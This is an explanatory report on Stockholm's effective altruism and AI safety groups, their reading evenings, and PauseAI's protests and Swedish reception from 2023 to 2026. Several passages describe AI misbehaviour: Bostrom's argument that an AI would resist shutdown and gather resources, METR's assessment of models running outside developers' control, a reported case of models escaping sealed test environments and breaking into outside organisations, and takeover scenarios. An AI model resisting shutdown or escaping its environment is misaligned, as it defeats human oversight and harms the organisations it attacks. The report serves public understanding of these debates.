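# Effective Altruism Sweden, EA Stockholm and the PauseAI protests in Stockholm, 2023–2024

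## Who made up Stockholm's AI safety scene, and what did its reading groups and events do?

Effective Altruism Sweden (Effektiv Altruism Sverige, EA Sweden) is the national organisation of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. A small scene concerned with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence grew up around its Stockholm office. Most people in the scene would call their cause AI safety, meaning research and advocacy to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. EA Stockholm, the local group, ran a book circle and helped put on talks. Students at KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology, had their own group. Stockholm AI Safety, a discussion group, met in EA Sweden's rooms. PauseAI Sweden, the Swedish branch of an international protest movement, wanted developers to stop training the most powerful AI systems until they could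 show that the systems were safe.

### How effective altruists came to worry about AI

The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, divides effective altruism into an "intellectual project", working out how to benefit others as much as possible, and a "practical project", acting on the answers. *Definition of effective altruism*, on the movement's online forum, reproduces the Centre's wording. Early effective altruists mostly compared charities, asking for instance how many lives a given sum spent on malaria nets would save. Effective altruists still judge a cause by its size, how much extra effort would help and how few people already work on it.

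The same reasoning, applied to the whole future, favours reducing existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Among the eight billion people now alive, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation. The number is far larger if one also counts the generations that would otherwise never exist, and charities that help people today struggle to match it.

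Effective altruism's interest in AI came largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that a very intelligent system might pursue almost any goal. Whatever the goal, the system would have reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down, since both would help it succeed. A superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability across all relevant fields, could therefore be dangerous without malice if its designers had got its goals slightly wrong. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped start the movement, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI that does not share human values at about one in ten.

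Those figures are Ord's judgement, since there is no series of past cases from which to calculate them. The argument from expected lives also faces a problem philosophers call cluelessness. If nobody can foresee the long-run effects of an action, multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous number of future lives may be little help in deciding what to do. In 2023, EA Sweden's talks included one by Joe Roussos on whether longtermists, people who give the far future great moral weight, can escape this problem.

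The public argument about AI changed in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit led by the Swedish-born physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the week before, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter allowed work on less powerful systems to continue, but no major laboratory paused.

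By May 2023, Americans seemed worried about AI and receptive to safety rules, according to *2023 news on AI safety animal welfare global health and more*, a round-up on the effective altruism forum. But they still tended to think nuclear war, climate change or an asteroid was more likely than AI to cause extinction.

### The groups and the people they shared

People who wanted to build the effective altruism movement in Sweden began meeting in 2015. Markus Anderljung, EA Sweden's full-time employee in 2018, described those first years in his plan for that year. The organisers held meetups in Stockholm but put most of their effort into student groups at Stockholm University, the Stockholm School of Economics and KTH. They founded the national organisation in September 2016, once they thought they had enough momentum, and a committee of five ran it through 2017. In its first year it drew about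 180 people to a talk by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founding philosophers. Anderljung acknowledged that EA Sweden had so far been "largely synonymous" with EA Stockholm.

Existential risk was part of the plan from early on. Anderljung counted the Swedes Bostrom, Tegmark and Anders Sandberg among the field's most influential figures, and he saw the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm as a useful local resource. He chose the political representation of future generations as his main project, following the model of a new group in the British parliament. He knew that politics made effective altruists nervous, and he wrote that one advantage of trying a campaign in a small country was that any damage to the movement's reputation might stay within the Swedish-speaking world.

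By the end of 2023, EA Sweden had grown to four staff, who filled 3.25 full-time posts, and 642 formal members, up from 520 a year before. Its formal members, board and annual meeting suggest an ordinary Swedish non-profit association (*ideell förening*), though neither Anderljung's plan nor EA Sweden's review of 2023 states the legal form. The budget for 2024 was $355,000, with 60% for staff and 15% for the office and co-working space. EA Sweden was €65,000 short, partly because the movement's central funders had less to give.

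It is hard to say how many of these people cared mainly about AI. In EA Sweden's survey, 51% of respondents were interested in AI safety, 40% in global health and wellbeing, and 36% in climate change. Respondents could evidently choose several causes, since the shares add up to more than 100%. Most of the survey data came from 73 people, who EA Sweden suspected were its most committed members, and 51% of that group would be about 37 people.

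EA Sweden also recorded four new AI safety groups for 2023, without naming them. Stockholm AI Safety may be one of them. When it began advertising on a new events site, before its spring 2026 meetings, its organisers wrote that it had already existed for a few years elsewhere. The group describes itself as a place to discuss the societal effects of AI in a Swedish context, and it welcomes researchers, developers, policymakers and anyone curious. It meets every other Wednesday evening at EA Sweden's office at Sveavägen 76 for lectures, debates, workshops and reading groups.

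The student group at KTH, EA KTH, covers a wider range of causes. On the student union's website, it offers lectures, workshops and a fellowship, which is a guided course in the movement's ideas, and lists advanced AI alongside pandemics, climate change, global health and animal suffering. The group's forum page, *Effective Altruism KTH*, lists 72 past events, which is a lot for a student society, but the total doesn't show how many were about AI.

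Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, after putting his job on hold out of worry about existential risk, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. Jonathan Salter, who was already running EA Stockholm, founded the Swedish branch.

Salter is the main link between the scene's groups. Chalmers' *AI Ethics* (2025) is the notice for an online seminar at which he criticised the AI safety movement. According to its speaker biography, he has directed EA Stockholm since 2019, founded and leads PauseAI Sweden, co-founded AI Safety Collab, and has spent 12 years in the AI safety movement. That would put his start around 2013, before the first Swedish meetups that Anderljung describes. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, and this one is flattering, but the posts it lists are specific.

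Earlier, Salter was active as a local organiser. In *All of JonathanSalter's Comments + Replies*, he asked other forum users for scripts and slides for a summer of introductory talks on effective altruism that he and others were planning in Sweden. On another occasion, Anderljung wrote the name of Göran Hägglund, a former leader of the Christian Democrats, and Salter pointed out that he had probably meant Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk. Anderljung thanked him and corrected it.

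AI Safety Collab, which Salter helped to found, lets small local groups run introductory courses without building everything themselves. Its parent organisation is the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS). According to ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter local organizer sign ups open*, the central team handles applications, infrastructure and the running of the programme, while the local organiser looks after the participants. This helps in a city where a few volunteers do most of the work.

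By late 2026, people other than its founder were active in PauseAI Sweden. PauseAI's list of national chapters gives only a first name, Carl, for Sweden, so the founder has either handed over the post or shared it with him. Göran Hådén (2026) wrote for the branch in the newspaper *Syre*, in *Bred samlingsregering mot AI-hoten* ("A broad unity government against the AI threats"). The best source on the members is Arbetsvärlden's interview with one of them, *Paula, 19, ordnar demonstration mot AI* (2026). Paula Lagos, who had left school six months earlier, sat on several of the association's committees and spent hours a day on its work. She was the youngest member, and said most of the others were middle-aged men who worked in AI development.

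Lagos had joined after seeing a documentary about AI that autumn, and did not mention coming to it through effective altruism. The membership she described also differs from EA Sweden's in 2023, when the average age was under 32 and women and non-binary people made up 38%. The comparison is weak because it sets one member's impression against a small survey from three years earlier, but the two organisations do not appear to draw on the same group of people.

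The tie between EA Stockholm and PauseAI Sweden is personal, through Salter. EA Sweden did not mention PauseAI in its review of 2023, and PauseAI's *International Paris AI Summit Protest for AI Safety (Stockholm, Sweden)*, the invitation to a demonstration in February 2025, does not mention any effective altruism group. Salter's double role is good evidence of his own beliefs, but not of what EA Sweden's board did. No known statement by EA Sweden supports the protests.

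Stockholm AI Safety uses EA Sweden's office at Sveavägen 76, but it is unclear whether it pays for the rooms or answers to EA Sweden in any way. EA Sweden offers office space, bookkeeping for projects and formal employment to a range of people whose work it likes, so a group that meets at the office does not necessarily speak for EA Sweden. In 2023, about 15 people used the co-working space at least two days a week.

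### From *Superintelligence* to the seminar room

People in Stockholm were reading about AI risk well before ChatGPT. A group planned to meet on Friday 17 March 2017, in room 1537 of a KTH building on Lindstedtsvägen, to discuss Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The invitation on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and AI, is titled *Superintellignce chapter 2* [sic] (2017), although its text lists chapter 1. People arrived from 17:45, someone summarised the chapter in 30 minutes, and free discussion followed, often with dinner afterwards. The organisers planned to cover a new chapter about every two weeks, so the book's 15 chapters would take more than half a year.

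A member of a Skype reading group that had worked through the same book advised following the more ambitious schedule in an existing reading guide and splitting chapter 9 in two. The KTH student group existed by then, and EA Sweden's student groups ran reading groups that year. But neither appears in the invitation, and the address alone does not show that this was an effective altruism event.

The next spring, AI week (2018), a week of talks and hackathons celebrating the technology's promise, devoted four hours on the afternoon of Saturday 19 May to effective altruism. Anderljung opened at two o'clock with an introduction to the movement. Karim Jebari then spoke on ethics in AI, and Erich Engelhardt covered technical safety and gave the audience a chance to work on safety experiments. The festival drew a different audience from a philosophy reading group, presumably including some people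 who built AI systems for a living.

EA Stockholm's book circle on *The Precipice* was slower and more carefully prepared. Its announcement lists four Thursdays (7 October, 28 October, 18 November and 9 December) but no year. The year was presumably 2021, the only one since Ord's book came out in 2020 in which 7 October has fallen on a Thursday. Marcus Widengren, who had a master's degree in theoretical philosophy, was to lead the evenings at The Park Södra, a venue in the south of the city. The first three meetings followed the three parts of the book, and the participants would choose the topic of the fourth together.

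Participants would get reading instructions and questions by email before each meeting. Meetings would open with a summary for anyone who had fallen behind, and people without the book could borrow a copy. Newcomers to the circle would have encountered AI as one of several catastrophic risks in *The Precipice*, alongside engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Ord discusses AI in the part set for the second evening.

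There are few dated public records of Stockholm meetings on AI from 2023 and 2024, the years of the open letter and the first PauseAI protests. The clearest is of a research seminar that the Institute for Futures Studies hosted on 31 May 2023, ten weeks after the letter. The institute's *Large language models, AI risk and AI alignment* (2023) does not mention any effective altruism group. The speaker was Häggström, professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg and an affiliated researcher at the institute. Anyone could register to attend at Holländargatan 13 or online.

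His subject was AI alignment, the attempt to give advanced AI goals and values that fit with human ones. In his view, humanity was handing over to machines the intelligence behind its success, and he asked what could possibly go wrong. He saw some hope in alignment research, and proposed to discuss its difficulties in light of how fast companies were developing and releasing large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

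Other activity in those two years is easier to place in Sweden or the Nordic countries than in Stockholm. EA Sweden held eight talks in 2023, some with EA Stockholm or other Nordic groups, but the three it highlighted in its review were about cluelessness, careers in EU policy and infant vaccination. It also helped run a book club on the Swedish translation of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, a case for taking the interests of future generations seriously. The idea for AI Safety Nordics came from a retreat EA Sweden organised for Nordic and Baltic group leaders. By early 2024, the initiative had put more than 100 people through introductory courses.

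AI Safety Gothenburg's *AI Safety courses* describes two courses, one on governance (policy, regulation and agreements between countries) and one on technical alignment. Both had set readings, weekly discussions and an optional research project. They started in week 9, from 26 February to 3 March, which fits the 2024 calendar. More than 20 groups around the world hosted the courses together. A Stockholm group may have been among them, but the announcement does not list the partners.

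A likely reason for the gap is that Stockholm AI Safety kept its early calendar on Facebook. A comment under *Stockholm ACX Meetups Everywhere Fall 2025* (2025), a gathering for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, directs people to an active AI safety group in the city that met every two weeks. This is probably Stockholm AI Safety, which met equally often. If it kept that schedule through 2023 and 2024, it would have held dozens of meetings, but there is no firm evidence of what its members read.

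### A Wednesday at Sveavägen 76

The spring of 2026 is much better documented. On 15 April, Häggström gave a lecture at Stockholm AI Safety, which the group also streamed online. In the title, he warned of thick fog, a precipice that might be close and a humanity unready for it. He later published the recording in a post, *The fog is thick*, where he wrote that the title was deliberately melodramatic but that he meant it. He wanted to take this audience past the usual basics, which suggests that he expected them to know those already.

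Two weeks later, on 29 April, the group held a reading evening on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation. An intelligence explosion is a run of very fast progress that begins when AI systems do the work of improving AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that it could bring a century of technological change in a decade or less, and that institutions would have to deal with new weapons, extreme concentrations of power and the moral status of digital minds nearly all at once. They think some of the preparation has to begin beforehand.

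The organisers asked people to read or listen to "a significant portion" of the essay before coming. They admitted it was long, and linked to a narrated version and to a notebook they had made in NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents. The evening began at six, with snacks. Participants rang the bell marked "Effektiv Altruism" and climbed two flights of stairs. The format was much like that of the 2017 KTH evening, except that the announcement did not mention a half-hour summary and left participants to prepare on their own.

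On 27 May the group took up a still newer text, the *Frontier Risk Report* from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The report had been published eight days earlier, whereas the book that Stockholm readers began in 2017 was nearly three years old at the time. METR assessed whether the most advanced models might start running outside their developers' control by looking at the models' means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that current models could plausibly do this only on a small scale, but warned that this might change within months. The organisers wanted everyone to read as much of the report as possible but accepted the overview thread as a minimum.

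Neither reading evening has a usable attendance figure. The organisers warned that the sign-up list on their events site was "not indicative" of total attendance, because they also advertised on Facebook. People may sign up in both places or sign up and not come, and regulars may come without signing up. Streamed lectures also have viewers who don't attend in person.

Attendance is hard to judge from online counts, especially very small ones. EA Sweden's *EAS Lunch 2nd edition* advertised a 15-minute introduction by Kelvin Soen to the AI race between the United States and China, at the same address, with discussion over lunch and co-working afterwards. The online count is two, which may be the whole audience or may leave out people who were already working in the office that day and joined in.

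## What did PauseAI demand, and did Stockholm take part in its protests of 2023–2024?

PauseAI wanted governments to stop companies from training more powerful AI systems, and it wanted people to protest publicly for this. It held international days of protest in October 2023 and May 2024, but there is no known record of a protest in Stockholm in either year. The first protest it is known to have announced for the city was in February 2025, and the first with a published turnout took place on 5 December 2026.

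### What PauseAI asked for

PauseAI wanted a halt to training AI models more powerful than GPT-4, according to DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024). The open letter of March 2023 had set the same limit, but PauseAI appealed first to governments rather than laboratories and set no end date for the pause. Gordon (2024) reported in TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* that the protesters would let development continue only if companies first allowed thorough safety tests of their models. Under the pause, people could have kept using the existing version of ChatGPT.

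For the protest of 21 October 2023, PauseAI (2023) addressed three groups separately. It asked policymakers to ban companies from building a superintelligence, through regulation and hardware limits that would apply before training began. The timing matters because a finished model is a set of files, which people can copy, leak or publish. PauseAI argued that once a new capability exists, it is very hard to control who gets it.

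PauseAI made a much milder request of the companies, asking them to say publicly that they supported a pause in principle. It did not ask any single company to drop out of the race, because it thought many people in the companies were afraid of what AI could do but felt locked in. It asked the third group, the people invited to the coming AI summit in Britain, to put safety ahead of economic growth.

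PauseAI supported all this with estimates and polls. It wrote that experts, on average, put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 14% and 40%, depending on the survey. It called that outcome "likely", although all of these estimates are below 50%. In an early version of its page for the following spring's protest, PauseAI (2024) lowered the bottom of the range to 9% but still used the word "likely". It also cited polls in which over 70% of people wanted to slow AI down and over 60% wanted regulation to prevent a superintelligence. No draft law would do that, and PauseAI blamed lobbying, since politicians were mostly meeting the heads of AI companies.

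PauseAI's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* set out the goal of a treaty in which states would agree to pause AI development until they understood the risks better. PauseAI thought a national law would not be enough, because a country that paused alone would fall behind the others, just as a company would. PauseAI also wanted an international AI safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. DailyAI pointed out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested something similar.

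PauseAI took its precedents from environmental law. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Under the Stockholm Convention of 2001, they banned or severely restricted long-lived poisons such as DDT and PCBs. Both are fair examples of countries giving up something useful together, but they dealt with substances already in the environment, whose effects scientists could measure. A treaty on AI would have to restrict systems that nobody had built yet, because of a danger that leading researchers disputed.

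### Why the protests followed the summits

In its first weeks PauseAI had the simpler aim of getting one government to host a summit. It made that demand outside Google DeepMind in London and Microsoft in Brussels in May 2023, and in Parliament Square on 8 June. The British government announced a summit within weeks of the first protest. PauseAI pointed out the timing, but timing alone is weak evidence that the protests had any influence.

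The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. PauseAI held its international protest eleven days earlier, when it could still hope to influence what the delegates discussed. It had little reason to expect a treaty. Matt Clifford, who was organising the summit for the prime minister, had already said that a pause would be premature and that he did not expect "hard controls" to come out of the summit. PauseAI quoted him in its press release, where its founder, Joep Meindertsma, praised Britain for taking the lead but complained that it lacked urgency.

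PauseAI protested again at Bletchley Park on the summit's opening day. About 100 people were invited, and the 28 countries attending signed a declaration that acknowledged the risks of AI, including the difficulty of controlling it. PauseAI considered the declaration an important first step but far from enough, because it was not binding.

PauseAI wanted delegates to the next summit to study AI safety before they came, and then spend a few days on it together before negotiating. The idea would have been familiar to Stockholm's reading groups. The suggested syllabus began with neural networks and large language models and went on to the central argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. PauseAI called the plan unconventional. It assumed that ministers would support a pause once they understood the argument, though people can understand Bostrom's argument and still disagree with it.

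The second summit was in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, and PauseAI called its next international protest for Monday 13 May. This time it wanted the delegates to make the new international agency their main goal. The protest was meant to persuade the few ministers who would attend "to be the adults in the room". The prospects were worse than before Bletchley. PauseAI had been expecting only a small virtual meeting, and DailyAI reported that several participants had pulled out. On the day of the protest, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a faster and more capable version of GPT-4, the model at which PauseAI wanted everyone to stop.

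### Stockholm in October 2023 and May 2024

PauseAI's page for its 21 October 2023 protest listed seven cities in six countries: San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. The press release on the same page omitted Boston and added Jerusalem and Berlin, bringing the total to eight countries. Neither list included Stockholm. The nearest listed city was Copenhagen, about 500 kilometres away.

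Both lists date from before the protest, and the first ended by inviting people in other countries to get in touch on Discord, a chat service, and add their own. A few people in Stockholm could therefore have organised something late. However, it is unclear when Jonathan Salter founded the Swedish branch, so it may not have existed yet.

PauseAI also kept a list of past protests, with 15 entries from May 2023 to February 2024. The list is fairly inclusive, since two entries were not officially PauseAI protests, but Stockholm does not appear in it. A separate PauseAI protest in the city during those months is therefore unlikely. Stockholm may still have taken part in the international protest on 21 October, which is listed as a single entry without any cities.

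There is less evidence for 13 May 2024. The early version of PauseAI's page lists only San Francisco and Berlin and gives the date as a Saturday, so someone had evidently copied the October page and begun to edit it. There is no known copy of the final list. Afterwards, Gordon reported protests in thirteen countries, including the United States, Britain, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. PauseAI's history names the same six countries in the same order, so one account may well derive from the other. DailyAI counted 14 cities and named New York, London, Sydney and São Paulo, all in countries Gordon had named.

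This leaves seven countries unaccounted for, and Sweden could be one of them. If both totals are right, only one of the thirteen countries had protests in two cities, so a Swedish protest would most likely have been a single gathering, probably in Stockholm, where Salter was based. But there is no known Swedish press or radio report of such a protest, and no known post by anyone who was there.

These events were small. In London, for example, Gordon found about 20 protesters outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, chanting "stop the race, it's not safe". Their worries were more varied than PauseAI's demands. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford student, accused AI companies in a speech of mistreating workers and stealing other people's work. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, said ChatGPT had cut demand for her services, but she worried most about the danger from future models.

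A TIME reporter was at the London protest to describe it. A protest by a handful of people in a city without such a reporter could easily have left no trace beyond a few photographs on social media. The lack of reports from Stockholm therefore doesn't prove that nobody protested there, but it's still unknown whether anyone did, or how many.

Lists of protests published in advance can omit places that take part and include protests that never happen. PauseAI's list for February 2025 has no city in Kenya, yet PauseAI later counted Kenya among the countries that had taken part. In July 2023, PauseAI cancelled a protest at the United Nations in New York that it had already announced.

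PauseAI has a page for another international protest in November 2024, but the cities are unknown. The protest may have been meant for the French summit, which PauseAI first expected that month but which took place in February 2025. PauseAI's list of milestones has nothing between May 2024 and February 2025, so the November protest was either minor or never happened.

Stockholm probably had no protest in October 2023, since Sweden was not among the eight countries PauseAI had named by the time of its press release. It is unclear whether there was one in May 2024. The best evidence against it is that in December 2026 Arbetsvärlden described the coming demonstration at Medborgarplatsen as PauseAI's first, which would be unlikely if the Swedish branch remembered an earlier one. This evidence is weaker because PauseAI had announced a protest in Stockholm almost two years before that article.

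### From the Paris summit to Medborgarplatsen

That earlier protest was for the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. PauseAI's *Next International Protest* lists 18 cities for 7–11 February, including Stockholm and three in Norway. The Stockholm invitation mentions 17 other protests, which matches that count. By then PauseAI no longer used GPT-4 as its limit. It wanted a pause on training anything more powerful than the most advanced AI of the day until people knew how to build such systems safely and keep them under control.

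In the Stockholm invitation, PauseAI made three requests of the organisers and delegates in Paris:

1. Create global agreements and regulations against serious and existential risks from AI, so that companies could not carry on a dangerous experiment unhindered.
2. Plan international bodies with enough resources and authority to enforce those agreements.
3. Share experience of how each country could help protect the common future and its own population.

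The first two demands repeat, in softer language, PauseAI's 2023 and 2024 calls for a treaty and an agency. The word "pause" appears only in the movement's name. The invitation also put more weight on harms people could already see, such as deepfakes, discrimination and addiction to technology, and mentioned them before human extinction. The aim may have been to reach people in Stockholm who would not have come to a protest about superintelligence.

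It is unclear whether anyone came. The invitation gave the place only as central Stockholm, and there is no known report of speakers or turnout. Arbetsvärlden's use of "first" could mean that the protest never took place, or that it was too small and informal for the later association to count. It could also be a mistake. Paula Lagos, the organiser the magazine interviewed, had joined only that autumn and may not have known about the protest.

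The demonstration of 5 December 2026 is much better documented. PauseAI Sweden asked people to gather at noon that Saturday at Medborgarplatsen, a square in the south of the city, under the slogan "Kontrollera AI – innan det är för sent!" ("Control AI – before it's too late!"). Lagos told Arbetsvärlden beforehand that the demonstrators would march through the city and then hear speeches, some by well-known AI researchers. She wanted more public pressure for political change but stressed that PauseAI did not want to ban AI. She worried that criminals could use the most advanced AI to attack water and electricity supplies, and that it might soon be beyond human control.

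The central demand had changed little since 2023. PauseAI Sweden wanted a pause in developing the most advanced systems until developers could make them safe. This time there was no summit to address. The protesters called on Sweden's new government to do more to control AI, according to Johansson (2026), in *Hundratals demonstrerade för en AI-paus*, a short report in the newspaper *Syre*. PauseAI Sweden also urged visitors to its website to email members of parliament. Swedish politicians are a more realistic target for a protest in Stockholm than delegates in Seoul, even if PauseAI still believed that only an international agreement could make a pause work.

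Johansson put the turnout at up to 800. The news service Omni, citing several Swedish media, reported several hundred, according to *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026), an AI-written article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll. The two figures are compatible, but it is unclear who did the counting for either, and there is no known count by PauseAI Sweden or the police. That could matter because organisers very often arrive at higher numbers than the police do, as Möller (2026) had warned in *Här är de största demonstrationerna i Sverige*, also in *Syre*. "Several hundred" is the safer figure, with 800 as the upper end.

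Even so, this was a large crowd for a protest about AI. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that PauseAI's British branch had never drawn 50 people to a protest until about 2025. When more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta on 28 February 2026, PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. The Stockholm protest may well have been larger, but it was still small by the standards of Swedish street politics. The Swedish Society for Nature Conservation estimated that about 50,000 people had joined a climate demonstration in the city that August.

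## How were the call for a pause and the protests received in Sweden?

Swedish researchers and commentators were debating a pause within weeks of the open letter of March 2023, and the best-documented responses opposed it. The Stockholm activists seem to have received much less attention until their demonstration in December 2026. Politicians were also late to address the question. In September 2026, a radio presenter asked all eight parties in the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, whether a pause was a good idea, and only the Green Party's representative raised a hand.

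### Press coverage of the activists

Jonathan Salter's speaker biography, which Chalmers published for his seminar in October 2025, describes PauseAI Sweden's advocacy as "featured prominently in mainstream Swedish media". It mentions no newspaper, programme or date, and there is no known article or broadcast about the branch from 2023 or 2024. Salter may have meant radio interviews or paywalled articles that are now hard to find, but the biography is the only known source for the claim.

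All known coverage dates from four days in December 2026. Arbetsvärlden, a magazine about working life, published the first piece, a warm profile of Paula Lagos, on 3 December. She worried that AI would be so much cheaper than people that unemployment would rise while money and power went to a few, and she thought trade unions might have to rethink what representing workers means. The article quoted no critic of PauseAI. Lagos said her warnings about deadly viruses and wars started by AI came from researchers, and the magazine did not pursue the claim further.

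*Syre* printed Hådén's opinion piece for the branch the next day and Johansson's very short news item after the demonstration. The newspaper's slogan is aimed at readers who want to change the world, so it was a friendly place for a protest movement. Omni's report of 5 December is better evidence of mainstream interest because, according to Techkoll, it cited several Swedish media, but it came fourteen months after Salter's biography.

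Swedish journalists were already writing a great deal about AI in 2024. Techarenan's *New study* (2024) describes an analysis by the company Mynewsdesk of more than 25,000 articles published over six months. Much of the coverage was about ethics and privacy, and journalists often praised what AI could do for healthcare. Compared with these topics, a few people's warnings about extinction may have seemed remote.

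There is also no known reply to the activists from a party, a minister or the Riksdag in 2023 or 2024. That would fit the argument in *Setting the AI Agenda*, by Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, that an elite outside party politics was leading the Swedish debate on AI while politicians stayed relatively silent.

### The Swedish objections of 2023

The idea of a pause quickly reached the large newspapers. Mathias Sundin, a former Liberal member of parliament who chaired the Warp Institute foundation, wrote in *Aftonbladet* that AI was not a threat and that there was no need to pause it. He wanted people to consider which breakthroughs a pause might prevent. FUF, a Swedish association for development issues, included his article in its round-up of the opinion pages for week 15, presumably 10–16 April 2023.

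Sara Mazur chaired WASP, a research programme on AI and software with a budget of more than six billion kronor. In *Open AI research the only way forward*, an interview with the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA), she doubted that anyone could slow the technology down: "I don't even know if it would be possible." She did not expect a six-month pause to happen, and it did not. She also argued that politicians needed knowledge to write good rules and that open research was how to get it, so the letter was a reason to do more research. She said it would be a shame to prevent harmless work that could save lives.

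Most of that work fell below the letter's limit. When IVA asked Mazur about GPT-SW3, a language model for the Nordic languages that WASP was helping to build, she said she was not worried because it was open, academic research with no commercial product. The letter contained no exception for academic research, but GPT-SW3 was far weaker than GPT-4, so the limit would not have applied to it. Her doubt about whether a pause could work is harder to answer, because a treaty of the kind PauseAI wanted would need the consent of governments that hoped to win the AI race.

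John Sinderwing, an AI consultant, said in KTH's *Trust in AI is far too low in Sweden* that a six-month pause would stop the good players while "all the bad ones continue". He thought exaggerated fear was already holding Sweden back. He said American companies were saving hundreds of thousands of dollars a year by using AI in logistics and administration, while most Swedish companies had not even begun to see the opportunities.

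Sinderwing's point about bad players is a strong argument against a voluntary pause, but a weaker one against the kind PauseAI had in mind, in which inspectors from an international agency would check compliance. How much weaker depends on whether the inspectors could find a secret training run, which he did not discuss.

His technical forecasts have aged badly. In the interview, which KTH published on 25 August 2023, he thought models like ChatGPT were reaching the limit of their capacity, and he dismissed the idea of AI acting on its own against human interests as science fiction. According to Uppsala University (2026), Anthropic reviewed its tests three years later and found three cases in which its models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed, and had broken into outside organisations. Much of the fault lay with people, because Anthropic had misconfigured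 its environments and OpenAI, which had a similar failure, was testing with its safeguards down. The incidents are poor evidence that AI has ambitions of its own, but they do show that it can act autonomously.

Dignum, Balkenius and colleagues (2023) argued in *Why We Shouldn't Pause Research on AI* that the letter had the wrong priorities. They wanted more work on governance, lasting research funding, and action on the effects AI was already having instead of alarm about "theoretical risks associated with superintelligence". They also wanted researchers in the humanities and social sciences to work alongside engineers, as they did in WASP-HS, WASP's sister programme. WASP-HS published the piece, so its praise for the programme is not entirely independent.

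A pause is compatible with governance, since the six months were meant for writing safety rules. The disagreement is over how much weight to give harms that have not happened yet. Researchers can interview and count the people an algorithm has discriminated against, but they cannot study the victims of a superintelligence in advance, and if the activists are right, it will be too late to study them afterwards.

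Wickberg (2023) was harsher, arguing in *The threat of a hostile AI turns into a PR stunt* that only the technology companies profited from the image of a dangerous superintelligence. Talk of enormous powers may well help a company sell its product, but it is hard to see how these companies would profit from PauseAI's call for governments to stop them from training their next models.

### Häggström's case for an emergency brake

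The fullest Swedish case for taking the risk seriously is *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is the greatest question of humanity's fate"), a speech that the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) gave in Lund on 13 May 2025. Häggström, who had signed the open letter, knew that several people in the room thought today's AI did not deserve to be called intelligent.

Häggström began with a recent study in *Nature*, in which doctors who could consult an AI system made less accurate diagnoses than the system did alone. Something similar had happened in chess. For years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone, but by the late 2010s the human no longer helped. Häggström thought the same could happen in nearly every part of society. Companies that kept people in charge of decisions would lose to companies that didn't,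 until people no longer governed at all, even if no machine ever rebelled. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment.

He also described a faster route. According to METR, AI systems in 2019 could handle programming tasks that take a human expert a few seconds, and in 2025 they could handle tasks that take about an hour. The length had doubled every seven months on average. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which a group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo had published that April, AI becomes as good at developing AI as the best humans in 2027. AI companies then run hundreds of thousands or millions of copies and reach superintelligence within months. In one of its two endings, humanity is extinct by 2030. Häggström stressed that all this was very uncertain.

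He rejected the objection that language models "only" predict the next word, arguing that Einstein was intelligent even though his brain consisted of atoms, each of them completely stupid. He also rejected the idea that silly mistakes disprove intelligence, and invited anyone in the audience who had never said anything stupid to raise a hand. He said an AI would not need to be better than people at everything to take power, or even know how to tie a shoelace.

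The Einstein example is a good answer to people who think that nothing intelligent can come from simple parts, but it does not show that an intelligent system would try to take control. Häggström based that claim on an argument much like Bostrom's about machines with the wrong goals, and on the fact that nobody had a convincing plan for giving them the right ones.

Häggström wanted to halt development of the most powerful AI systems so that alignment research could catch up. He admitted that the race between companies, and between the United States and China, made this difficult. He also asked his audience to help mobilise the public opposition to superhuman AI that polls suggested already existed. PauseAI, which he did not mention, was trying to do the same.

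### Would protest help?

People who share Häggström's worry disagree about this. Da Rui and Fournes make PauseAI's own case in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They think attempts to govern AI are more likely to succeed with a social movement behind them, and that people concerned about extinction have badly neglected to build one. One worry is that more skilled political operators could take over such a movement. For instance, large AI companies might support strict rules for everyone else and obtain an exemption for their own "safety research".

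Europe's protests against genetically modified crops are an encouraging precedent. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to the crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Supermarkets dropped the products, and several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved. A de facto moratorium on new approvals lasted from 1999 to 2002. The campaigners faced a rich industry and seem to have succeeded without demonstrations of tens of thousands of people.

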